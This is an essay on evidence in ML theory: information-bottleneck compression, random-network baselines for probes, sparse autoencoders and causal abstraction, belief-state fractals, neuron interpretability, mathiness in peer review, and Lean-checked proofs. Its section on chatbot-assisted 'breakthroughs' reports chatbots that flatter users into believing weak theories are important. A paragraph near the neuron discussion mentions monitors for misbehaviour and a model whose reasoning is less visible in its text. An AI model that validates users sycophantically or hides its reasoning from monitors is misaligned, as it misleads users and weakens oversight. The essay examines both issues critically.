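In 2015 Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed a theory of deep learning based on mutual information, the average number of bits that one variable reveals about another. (Integrated information theory uses a different quantity, which depends on a system's wiring.) Let $X$ be the input, $T$ the activity of one layer and $Y$ the correct label. A network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs needs at most one bit about each photograph, so a good layer can discard the colour of the sofa. In the theory, the ideal layer minimises

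$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

where $\beta$ sets how much a bit about the label is worth compared with a bit about the input.

In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby estimated both quantities during training and reported two phases. The layers first gained information about the input and the label during a short fitting phase, then lost information about the input during a much longer compression phase. *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (2019) explains that this was surprising because nothing in the training objective rewards compression. Tishby and his collaborators attributed the compression to randomness in the training procedure, which would gradually erase details that don't help with the label. They also argued that compression is why networks do well on new data instead of memorising the old.

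Andrew Saxe and colleagues challenged this in 2018. The original networks used tanh, which limits each unit's output to between −1 and 1. Many later networks use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Saxe and colleagues found a compression phase with tanh but not with ReLU. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) recounts their conclusion that compression came from functions that flatten out at both ends, not from learning itself.

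How researchers estimated the information matters just as much. In an ordinary network, the input determines the activity of every layer. If the inputs vary continuously, the true mutual information between the input and a layer is usually infinite. With a finite set of inputs, it stays constant as long as no two inputs produce identical activity. The early studies found changing values because they sorted the activity into bins.

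A single unit can show the effect. Suppose its input is equally likely to be any of eight values, ±0.2, ±0.4, ±0.6 and ±0.8, and the unit multiplies the input by a weight, then applies tanh or ReLU. An observer sorts the outputs into bins 0.25 wide and calculates the information from the bins.

| Weight | Estimate with tanh | Estimate with ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 bits | 0 bits |
| 1 | 2.5 bits | 1.5 bits |
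| 10 | 1.0 bits | 2.0 bits |
| True value at every weight | 3 bits | 2 bits |

As the weight grows, the tanh unit seems to fit and then compress, while the ReLU unit seems only to fit, even though the true information never changes.

The fall in the tanh estimate still reflects a real clustering of the outputs. At a weight of 10, they form two tight clusters, one for positive inputs and one for negative, which is useful if the task is to tell them apart. According to the review *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a 2021 study found that the fall in estimated information is essentially this geometrical compression. The measurements are therefore better evidence that the outputs cluster than that the network loses information.

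Later results were mixed. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports compression when a different estimator is used. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) calculated the information exactly, using networks whose units can take only a limited number of values. It found compression in the output layer but none in the hidden layers of ReLU networks. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Marylou Gabrié and colleagues did find compression with ReLU, on tasks that mix relevant and irrelevant information. But they saw no clear link between compression and performance on new data, according to *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019). Other studies did find such a link, while one study of networks without a squeezing function showed that they can generalise without compressing.

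Tishby's critics argued only that compression is not a universal phase of training. *Justices for Information Bottleneck Theory* (2023) defends the theory by adding an auxiliary function that covers networks with and without a compression phase. This makes the theory fit more results, but unless the new function can predict which networks will compress, the theory gives up the prediction that made the original interesting.

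### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal seemed to depend on the photographs. A scan covers thousands of places, and the analysis tests each one separately. If 10,000 places contain only noise, about 500 will pass a test at the usual 5% level. Researchers can prevent this by correcting for the number of tests.

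Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on neural networks has the same problem in a harder form. A correction for many tests removes patterns that are due to chance, but some patterns are real and would be there without any training. They propose comparing the trained network with random ones. For a probe, which is a simple classifier that tries to read some fact from a network's activity, the procedure has four steps:

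1. Train the probe on the trained network's activity and record its accuracy on held-out examples.
2. Make $B$ copies of the network with the same architecture but random weights.
3. Train a new probe on each copy in exactly the same way and record its accuracy.
4. Count the copies whose probes do at least as well as the original. If there are $c$ of them, calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + c}{B + 1}$$

If three copies out of 100 match the original, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, just below 0.05, so the test can take little compute.

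Méloux and colleagues used 1,000 film reviews to compare probes on BERT, an early Google language model, with probes on 100 copies with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model distinguished positive reviews from negative ones far better than guessing. But no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of the random copies, although the later layers came closer to a detectable difference. Random layers still turn different words into different patterns, so a probe can learn that the pattern for "terrible" goes with negative reviews. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers clearly beat the random copies.

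A third experiment used a less drastic null model. Researchers used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activity that their names produced in Pythia-160M, a small open model. They kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input, and randomised only the later layers. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers lowered this to 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers kept it slightly higher than the random ones did, with a clear gap by the final layers. This comparison showed that the later layers add to the geographic information in the embeddings, whereas randomising the whole network would have tested whether training created any of that information.

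More than one explanation can pass such a test. Méloux and colleagues describe a network in which two units, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is on if either unit is on. A researcher who silences B finds that A is sufficient, and one who silences A finds that B is. Each researcher has a simple circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly. To find out that both units matter, they would need a different experiment, such as forcing A on while the input is off. The output then comes on, which a circuit containing only B can't explain.

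### Sparse autoencoders on untrained models

Sparse autoencoders are a more ambitious tool than probes. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few "latents" from a very large set. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to one concept. To check this, they usually have a language model describe what a latent responds to, based on text that activates it, and then use the description to pick out the words that activate the latent in other examples.

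Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this check to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three versions that had random weights and a control in which every occurrence of a word got a new random embedding. They trained each autoencoder on 100 million tokens, allowed it to use 32 latents at a time, and scored 100 of its latents.

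In the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Unlike the control, a random network gives "small" the same embedding every time it appears, so a latent can respond to that one word and a language model can easily describe the latent. Heap and colleagues found latents of this kind for "small", "tasks" and "papers". These latents are interpretable but reveal nothing that the network learned.

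A different measurement did separate trained models from random ones. Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each latent's activity across tokens, which is low if the latent responds to a single word. Entropy stayed low in random models but rose in the later layers of trained ones. Some latents in trained models responded to many different words and still had accurate descriptions. The researchers therefore don't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models. The usual scores also separated the two somewhat better in smaller models, and an earlier study of one-layer models had found a clear difference.

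### When any algorithm fits any network

Probes and autoencoders can show that a network contains some information, but not that the network uses it. Causal abstraction tests this by changing the network's activity. For example, a model should complete "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". It might do so by recording whether the giver was named first or second, and then choosing the other person. To test this theory, a researcher runs the model on a sentence whose giver was named first, and copies the activity that supposedly stores this fact into the run about the mango. If the theory is right, the model should now answer "Kristi". The theory's score is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

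The stored fact may be spread over many units, so researchers first train an "alignment map", a reversible function that rearranges the activity into separate parts. They usually allow only linear maps, which amount to rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild conditions any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task. The main condition is that each layer keeps all the information about the input.

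The proof works because the map can carry out the algorithm itself. The layer still contains the whole sentence, so a complicated enough map can compute who gave the mango and put the answer in a separate compartment. When the researcher changes that compartment, the map can translate the change into whatever activity makes the network print "Kristi". This can happen even if the network never recorded who was named first.

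Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest sizes had learned the task. With a complex map, the algorithm still scored 100% on models of every size with random weights. These scores came from held-out sentences, so even correct predictions on them weren't enough to show that the network used the algorithm. The comparison with random networks exposed this problem, which was much smaller for linear maps. They came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model.

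The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data. In a smaller network that checked whether short lists of numbers were equal, one of the three algorithms stayed at about 50% even with a complex map. Still, a high score means little unless researchers limit the map, and they can justify the limit only with evidence about how networks store information. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some, reporting no known case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. Linearity is therefore a linking assumption that has held so far in large language models.

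### A fractal predicted before the measurement

One geometric theory made a detailed prediction about a network's activity that could easily have failed. The theory starts from a process with hidden states, such as a machine that repeatedly prints a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point has to work out where the machine is in its cycle. After reading "01", the reader can be certain that a random digit comes next. After reading "10", the reader should think the machine is equally likely to be at the step that prints a 0 or the step that prints a 1.

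In both cases the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the digit after that differs. After "01" it will certainly be a 0, and after "10" it will be a 1 three times out of four. A good predictor must therefore keep track of more than the odds for the next digit. If $\eta$ is the reader's list of probabilities for the hidden states, the correct update after reading a token $x$ is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

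where $T^{(x)}$ is a table of the chances that the machine prints $x$ and moves from one state to another. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. For some processes, the beliefs that a reader can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, calculated this fractal for a process with three states and three tokens. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, only to predict the next token. They then used linear regression to map the 64 numbers that describe its activity at the last layer to the three probabilities, and found the predicted fractal.

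To check whether a regression on 64 numbers could draw almost any shape, Shai and colleagues kept the fractal but shuffled which input belonged to which point. The regression then put every input near the centre of the triangle. With the original pairing, they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and applied it to the other 80%. The fractal was still there, and the error was about the same. The pattern also emerged gradually during training, which makes it unlikely that the architecture alone produced it.

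A second process tested whether the network tracks more than the next token. The process has 36 possible beliefs, many of which imply the same odds for the next token. Distances between beliefs in the theory accounted for 95% of the variation in the corresponding distances inside the network, whereas differences in next-token odds accounted for only 31%. This time the pattern could be recovered only by a regression on all the layers together, not from the last layer or any other single layer. The theory permits this, because the last layer needs only the odds for the next token. But the theory doesn't determine where the rest of the information should be, so the researchers could look for the pattern in more than one place.

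Unlike Losada, who never compared his equations with measured curves, Shai and colleagues derived a shape from the training data and compared it with the network point by point. They didn't change the network's activity to see whether its predictions changed too, so their result doesn't show that the network uses the beliefs. Optimal prediction alone doesn't guarantee the linear pattern. A hand-built transformer solves the second task perfectly without it, so finding the pattern in trained networks is a discovery about training.

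Extending the test to large language models is difficult. The processes in the experiments had three to five states and two or three tokens, while a language model has a vocabulary of more than 50,000. Researchers can't write down the hidden states behind ordinary text, so they can't calculate the correct beliefs to compare with the network. There would also be more hidden states than the network has dimensions, so it would have to compress the beliefs, and the theory would need to predict which distinctions the compression would preserve. A fractal-looking cloud of points in a large model would be much weaker evidence than the original result. Board games might be a useful intermediate step, because the position determines what a player needs to know and researchers can calculate it exactly.

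### Whether single neurons are meaningful

Researchers use linear maps and sparse autoencoders to look for concepts in directions that mix many neurons. The usual reason is that single neurons often respond to unrelated things (Anthropic, 2023). In one image model, the same neuron responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores them in overlapping directions.

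In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. He traced most of the confusion in the image model to flaws in its architecture, made worse by weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. He estimated that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main job if positive and negative activity are counted separately. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

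Others had reached similar conclusions by different routes. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the latents of sparse autoencoders do. In November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron responds both to text about a password cracker and to text about the Gospels. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John", for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, but its activations alone look like a random mixture. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled.

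This is good evidence against the idea that most neurons are arbitrary mixtures at any given moment. It doesn't rule out neurons that play unrelated roles on different occasions. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so facts are still spread out even if the neurons involved are readable.

Whether only a few neurons matter at a time depends on whether one measures their share or their number. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested a model that routes each token to a few specialised parts. When they kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen parts, the model's loss rose by just 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons.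 Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. The share shows how sparse a model is, but the number matters more to someone who has to read all the active neurons.

The dispute doesn't affect the belief fractal. Rotating all of a layer's activity preserves every distance, and a linear regression works just as well afterward, but each new axis mixes many of the old neurons. This kind of geometry therefore can't show whether neurons are special. Comparing neurons with random directions can test this, and Tigges and colleagues include baselines of that type. Descriptions of neurons also need to be compared with descriptions from an untrained network, since Heap and colleagues' random models got good scores too. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026)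 also raises the question of whether results from open models carry over to companies' unpublished architectures.

Some practical uses don't depend on who is right. Researchers can judge a monitor by how much known misbehaviour it catches, whatever units it uses. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to decompose networks completely to catching and explaining unwanted behaviour. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its text reveals less. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons chosen by a Claude agent or a simple similarity search generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

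## Why equations persuade readers and reviewers

### Mathiness in economics and machine learning

In 2015, Paul Romer criticized mathiness in research on economic growth. He argued that in a good theory, a word corresponds closely to a symbol, and the symbol to something people can observe. In Robert Solow's 1956 growth theory, "capital" stood for a variable in the equations, figures in the national accounts, and actual machines and buildings. Romer contrasted this with a 2010 theory that called a new input to production "location" but, in his view, gave the label no meaning. The theory had symbols and results but no linking assumption. Romer wrote that mathiness leaves "ample room for slippage between statements in natural language versus formal language".

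*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) applies the word "mathiness" to machine learning. Early in Lipton's PhD, an experienced colleague advised adding more equations to a paper. The colleague didn't endorse the practice but explained that equations tend to convince reviewers of a paper's technical depth, even when they are hard to decipher. Steinhardt admitted to writing a passage on "staged strong Doeblin chains" that had little to do with the algorithm in the same paper. Lipton and Steinhardt also cited the paper that introduced Adam, a popular method for training neural networks. Its theorem covers a simpler class of problems than the method was meant for, and other researchers later found a mistake in the proof, although Adam worked well in experiments.

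Lipton and Steinhardt picked examples and didn't count how often any of this happened. Researchers have since measured parts of it, mostly using reviews from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that makes them public. Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, found that 2025 submissions with more equations and tables got higher scores for their contribution. That fits the colleague's advice, but it would also happen if papers with more to contribute needed more equations. The study capped its count at ten equations per paper, so a paper with a dozen counts the same as one with a hundred.

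Many reviewers don't discuss the mathematics. *PRAIB* (2026), which compares human and AI reviews, reports that 42.7% of human reviews engaged substantively with equations or formal results, though some of the others presumably concerned papers with little mathematics. Equations that a reviewer doesn't examine can influence the score only by how they look.

AI reviewers vary more. In the same comparison, GPT-5 engaged with the mathematics in 75.8% of its reviews and DeepSeek in 28.6%. *QEDBENCH* (2026) tested whether AI graders gave higher marks to university-level proofs with dense notation, an effect it calls "proof-by-intimidation". Two of the three graders did, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.16, while GPT-5.2 Pro showed no significant tendency. Each correlation accounts for less than 3% of the variation in marks, and part of that may be because better proofs contain more notation.

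*Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (Qin, Jie and colleagues, 2026) compared the ratings of four AI models with those of human reviewers on 7,083 ICLR submissions from 2024. The models generally gave higher scores than people did, but after adjusting for other features of the papers, this gap was 0.10 to 0.29 points smaller, on a ten-point scale, for the third of papers with the most formulas than for the third with the fewest. Formulas may impress human reviewers and raise their scores more than the models' scores, or the models may score theoretical work too low. Garbled formulas in the extracted text could also have lowered the models' scores. The difference associated with formulas is small. Long titles went with a gap that was 0.74 to 0.91 points larger.

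### A sentence of nonsense

Unlike these studies, *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) experimentally varied whether an abstract included an equation. Eriksson used an online marketplace for small paid tasks to recruit 200 American adults who had a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research. They read the abstracts of two published papers, one on food sharing among foragers and the other on how a criminal record affects job applications, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. For each participant, one of the abstracts, chosen at random, ended with an extra sentence announcing a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation in brackets. Eriksson had adapted the sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and neither original abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for.

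| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 points |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 points |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 points |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 points |
| All | 200 | 4.7 points |

The overall advantage is statistically significant but modest, at a little over a fifth of a standard deviation. The difference between people from the humanities and social science and those from mathematics, science and technology is about 8 points, give or take 6. Eriksson suspected that mathematical training explains this difference but pointed out that the groups may differ in other ways. People who had read over 100 research reports were swayed at least as much as those who had read 10 to 100.

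The experiment also can't separate the effect of the equation from that of the words around it. Someone who reads that the researchers developed a mathematical model may reasonably conclude that they did more work, and would perhaps have rated the abstract just as highly without any symbols. A third version of each abstract, with the sentence but not the equation, would have shown how much the symbols contributed.

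People often cite this result, but nobody seems to have published a direct replication. Research on similar effects gives some reason for caution. One study found that people prefer scientific explanations that include irrelevant details from a more basic science, such as neuroscience in an explanation of behaviour. FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records one failed attempt to replicate this finding. But that attempt also found no clear preference for good explanations over bad ones, which was a strong effect in the original study, so it may not have been sensitive enough to detect either effect.

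### Why biologists cite equations less

Biology papers with many equations seem to be cited less than others, although we might expect the reverse if equations impress people. Fawcett and Higginson (2012), in *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, counted the equations in all 649 papers that three leading journals of ecology and evolution published in 1998, and looked up how often other scientists had cited them by 2011. Each additional equation per page of the main text went with 28% fewer citations. For citations from nontheoretical papers, the drop was 35%. Citations from theoretical papers showed no such drop, and long papers received somewhat more of them if they had many equations.

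Fawcett and Higginson found that equations in an appendix made no detectable difference to citations, and they suggested moving some equations there from the main text. The evidence for this advice is weaker than it sounds, because the 95% confidence interval for appendix equations runs from 35% fewer citations to 52% more, which includes the 28% drop they found for equations in the main text.

Gibbons (2012), in *Do not throw equations out with the theory bathwater*, reanalysed the data and allowed the effect to differ between journals. In The American Naturalist, which publishes more theory than the other journals, citations increased with equation density. Gibbons also suggested that biologists might be avoiding theory rather than equations. Most new theories turn out to be wrong, so an empirical biologist may sensibly wait for one to gain support before citing it. Citation counts can't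 separate these explanations unless someone measures how theoretical a paper is without counting its equations.

Physicists then argued about whether equations also reduce citations in their field. Physics World reports that Jonathan Kollmer and colleagues found no link between equations and citations in 1,000 papers from Physical Review Letters. Higginson and Fawcett (2016), in *Equation-dense papers receive fewer citations*, analysed papers from the same journal and concluded that there was a link. Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas (2016), in *Reply to comment on ‘Are physicists afraid of mathematics?’*, answered that the data were too noisy to attribute lower citation counts to mathematics.

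Eriksson's result is compatible with the biologists' habits because rating a paper is different from using it. Eriksson's participants could admire the equation without understanding it, because their task didn't require them to. A field biologist who wants to build on a theory has to work through the mathematics or find an easier paper. Fawcett and Higginson favour a similar explanation, suggesting in a University of Exeter statement that busy scientists may skip articles that take too much effort to digest. The same biologist could therefore rate an equation-dense paper highly as a reviewer and never cite it.

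Peer review could contribute to the drop in citations. If reviewers accept some papers because the equations impressed them, the equation-dense papers that get published will be a little weaker on average, and readers will have less reason to cite them. To find out, researchers could show the same scientists abstracts with and without a relevant equation and ask them both to rate the work and to choose a paper to base their next experiment on. If the effort of reading equations puts readers off, including one should raise a paper's ratings but make scientists less likely to choose it.

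### Breakthroughs made with a chatbot

Producing a page of plausible mathematics used to take training, so equations were at least some evidence that the author had it. Anyone with a chatbot can now produce one in a minute. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, a September 2025 post by eggsyntax on the forum LessWrong, addresses people who wrongly believe they have made a major discovery with a chatbot's help. In a typical case, someone with no published research in the field has a long conversation with a chatbot, which puts their ideas into mathematical terms and assures them that the result is important. The subject is often physics, AI or consciousness, and the text tends to contain words like "recursive", "fractal", "quantum" and "coherence".

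Eggsyntax recommends three steps:

1. Give a summary of the theory to a leading model that has no memory of earlier conversations, without revealing whose theory it is, and ask for a critical analysis. Decide beforehand how much weight to put on the answer.
2. State a specific, quantitative hypothesis, register what it predicts, and run an experiment that could prove it wrong.
3. Only then write up the shortest possible version, with the data, and ask people for feedback.

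The first step takes a few minutes, and concealing the author matters because chatbots tend to validate what users present as their own. This step is better at catching bad theories than at confirming good ones. *LLM-REVal* (2025), a study of AI reviewers, found that AI-written papers beat human-written papers on the same topic 66% of the time and lost 26% of the time. Unless the AI-written papers were better, a second chatbot may overrate a theory that the first one helped to write.

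The second step is to make a held-out prediction that rival theories don't share, which most theories in this field lack. This step also drew the most substantial objection. One commenter argued that science isn't a fixed series of tests to pass, since scientists also explain existing results, build instruments and make observations without a hypothesis. The commenter preferred to ask whether people know the state of the art in the field and have done the hard work of making their idea useful to other scientists. For a vague theory, that work would mostly be making it quantitative and comparing it with existing data, so the two tests are often equivalent. Eggsyntax agreed with most of this but feared that people fooled by a chatbot would take "you don't always need an experiment" as permission to skip the experiment.

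Another commenter doubted that anyone capable of real research would fall into the trap, arguing that chatbots were useful only to people who could have done the work themselves. Eggsyntax thought this was too strong and cited blind tests in which judges rated models' research ideas at least as highly as people's. The post also argues against dismissing an idea just because a chatbot was involved.

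Moderators and editors can't run every theory through three steps, so they have looked for quicker filters. LessWrong rejects posts that a language model wrote or heavily assisted with, and has a separate label for posts whose authors seem to have been misled by a chatbot's flattery. In October 2025 arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, stopped taking survey and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already accepted them. Its moderators said language models had made such papers quick and easy to write.

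STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is requiring every 2027 submission to include a video in which an author explains the work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee wrote that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The experimental rules allow authors and reviewers to use AI, but authors can submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names. By November 2026 the public list had 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 at earlier editions. The videos make it harder to submit mathematics that none of the authors can explain, though they don't show whether a theorem is true.

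### What a checked proof leaves open

STOC's organisers have good reason not to ban AI. In September 2026 Anthropic released a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid, and released a Lean version of that proof too. Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026) describe both in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, and consider an AI-generated proof trustworthy if Lean accepts it, it proves the intended statement, and it relies only on accepted axioms. A reader then doesn't have to trust the AI model, and impressive notation doesn't help a faulty proof pass the check.

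Physicists need more than this. Krippendorf and colleagues give the example of a particle with a positive mass $m$ and a velocity $v$, whose kinetic energy they define as $\tfrac12 mv^2$. Lean confirms in a few lines that this energy is never negative. They distinguish three questions:

- Does the proof establish the formal statement?
- Does the formal statement express what the physicist meant?
- Are the assumptions appropriate for the system under study?

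Lean checks only whether the proof follows from the definitions. People have to judge whether the definitions express the intended physics, and they need observations to tell whether the model describes a real particle.

The same limits apply to theories of chatbots. Take the equation in which each message contains some unprompted thanks, $b$, plus a fraction $c$ of the thanks in the message before. It implies that

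$$x_t - \frac{b}{1-c} = c^{\,t}\left(x_0 - \frac{b}{1-c}\right)$$

so if $c$ is between 0 and 1, the conversation approaches the level $b/(1-c)$ from any starting point. Lean could verify this, and would accept exactly the same proof if $x_t$ stood for the water level in a leaking tank. The proof doesn't show that one number per message captures what the theorist meant by gratitude, or that a real chatbot responds only to the latest message. An experimenter who interrupts the conversation with a question about tax law would learn something about the chatbot that no proof could supply.

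Formalising an argument still helps, because it requires the author to write down every assumption. Formalisation exposed a gap in a widely cited 2006 physics paper, whose stability condition for a model with two Higgs fields missed some edge cases. But Krippendorf and colleagues find that AI models are worse at choosing definitions than at writing proofs, and a poorly chosen definition can go unnoticed in thousands of lines of correct code. They warn that AI models now produce huge collections of Lean code whose definitions no person has read.

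One of their remedies is to prove simple facts that ought to hold if a definition is right, much as programmers test software. AI is good at generating such tests. Suppose a theorist defines an attractor as any level at which the average score of many conversations settles. One useful test would check that the definition excludes spliced conversations, which have the same averages as real ones but no pull towards any level. The definition fails this test, so the theorist would know it was wrong before collecting any conversations.
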